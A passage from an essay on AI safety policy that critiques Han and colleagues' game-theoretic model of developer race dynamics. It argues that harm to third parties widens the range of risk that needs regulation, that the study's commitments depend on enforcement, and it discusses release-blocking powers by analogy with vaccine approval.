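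This is a clever answer to over-regulation, but it assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. Suppose it also does other people harm worth nine times the prize. Taking risks is then better overall only if *s*(1 − *p* − 9*p*) > 1. With *s* at 1.5, the chance of disaster must be below about 3%, rather than 33%. Developers' own incentives are unchanged, so they still take risks when that chance is as high as 78%. The range that needs a rule therefore grows from 33–78% to 3–78%, and an honest refusal to promise is no longer harmless. Faster AI might also bring other people large benefits, which would raise the 3% threshold. Han and colleagues' result is a good reason to be wary of penalties when accidents are small and harm only the developer, but it is a poor guide to catastrophes.

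The study also doesn't support promises without enforcement. In the study, either a rival or an outside institution punishes developers who break their promises by slowing them down. Han and colleagues give the European Union and the United Nations as examples of outside institutions. This arrangement is closer to supervised self-regulation than to the White House accord, which has no penalties.

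Han and colleagues also compare AI with vaccines. A vaccine maker can't profit until it has shown the authorities that its product is safe, whereas an AI developer can usually release a model and profit at once. Amodei proposes giving government the power to block releases, which would make AI more like vaccines because a developer that skipped the tests could not sell its model. This power would not prevent accidents that happen before release, like the July attack.
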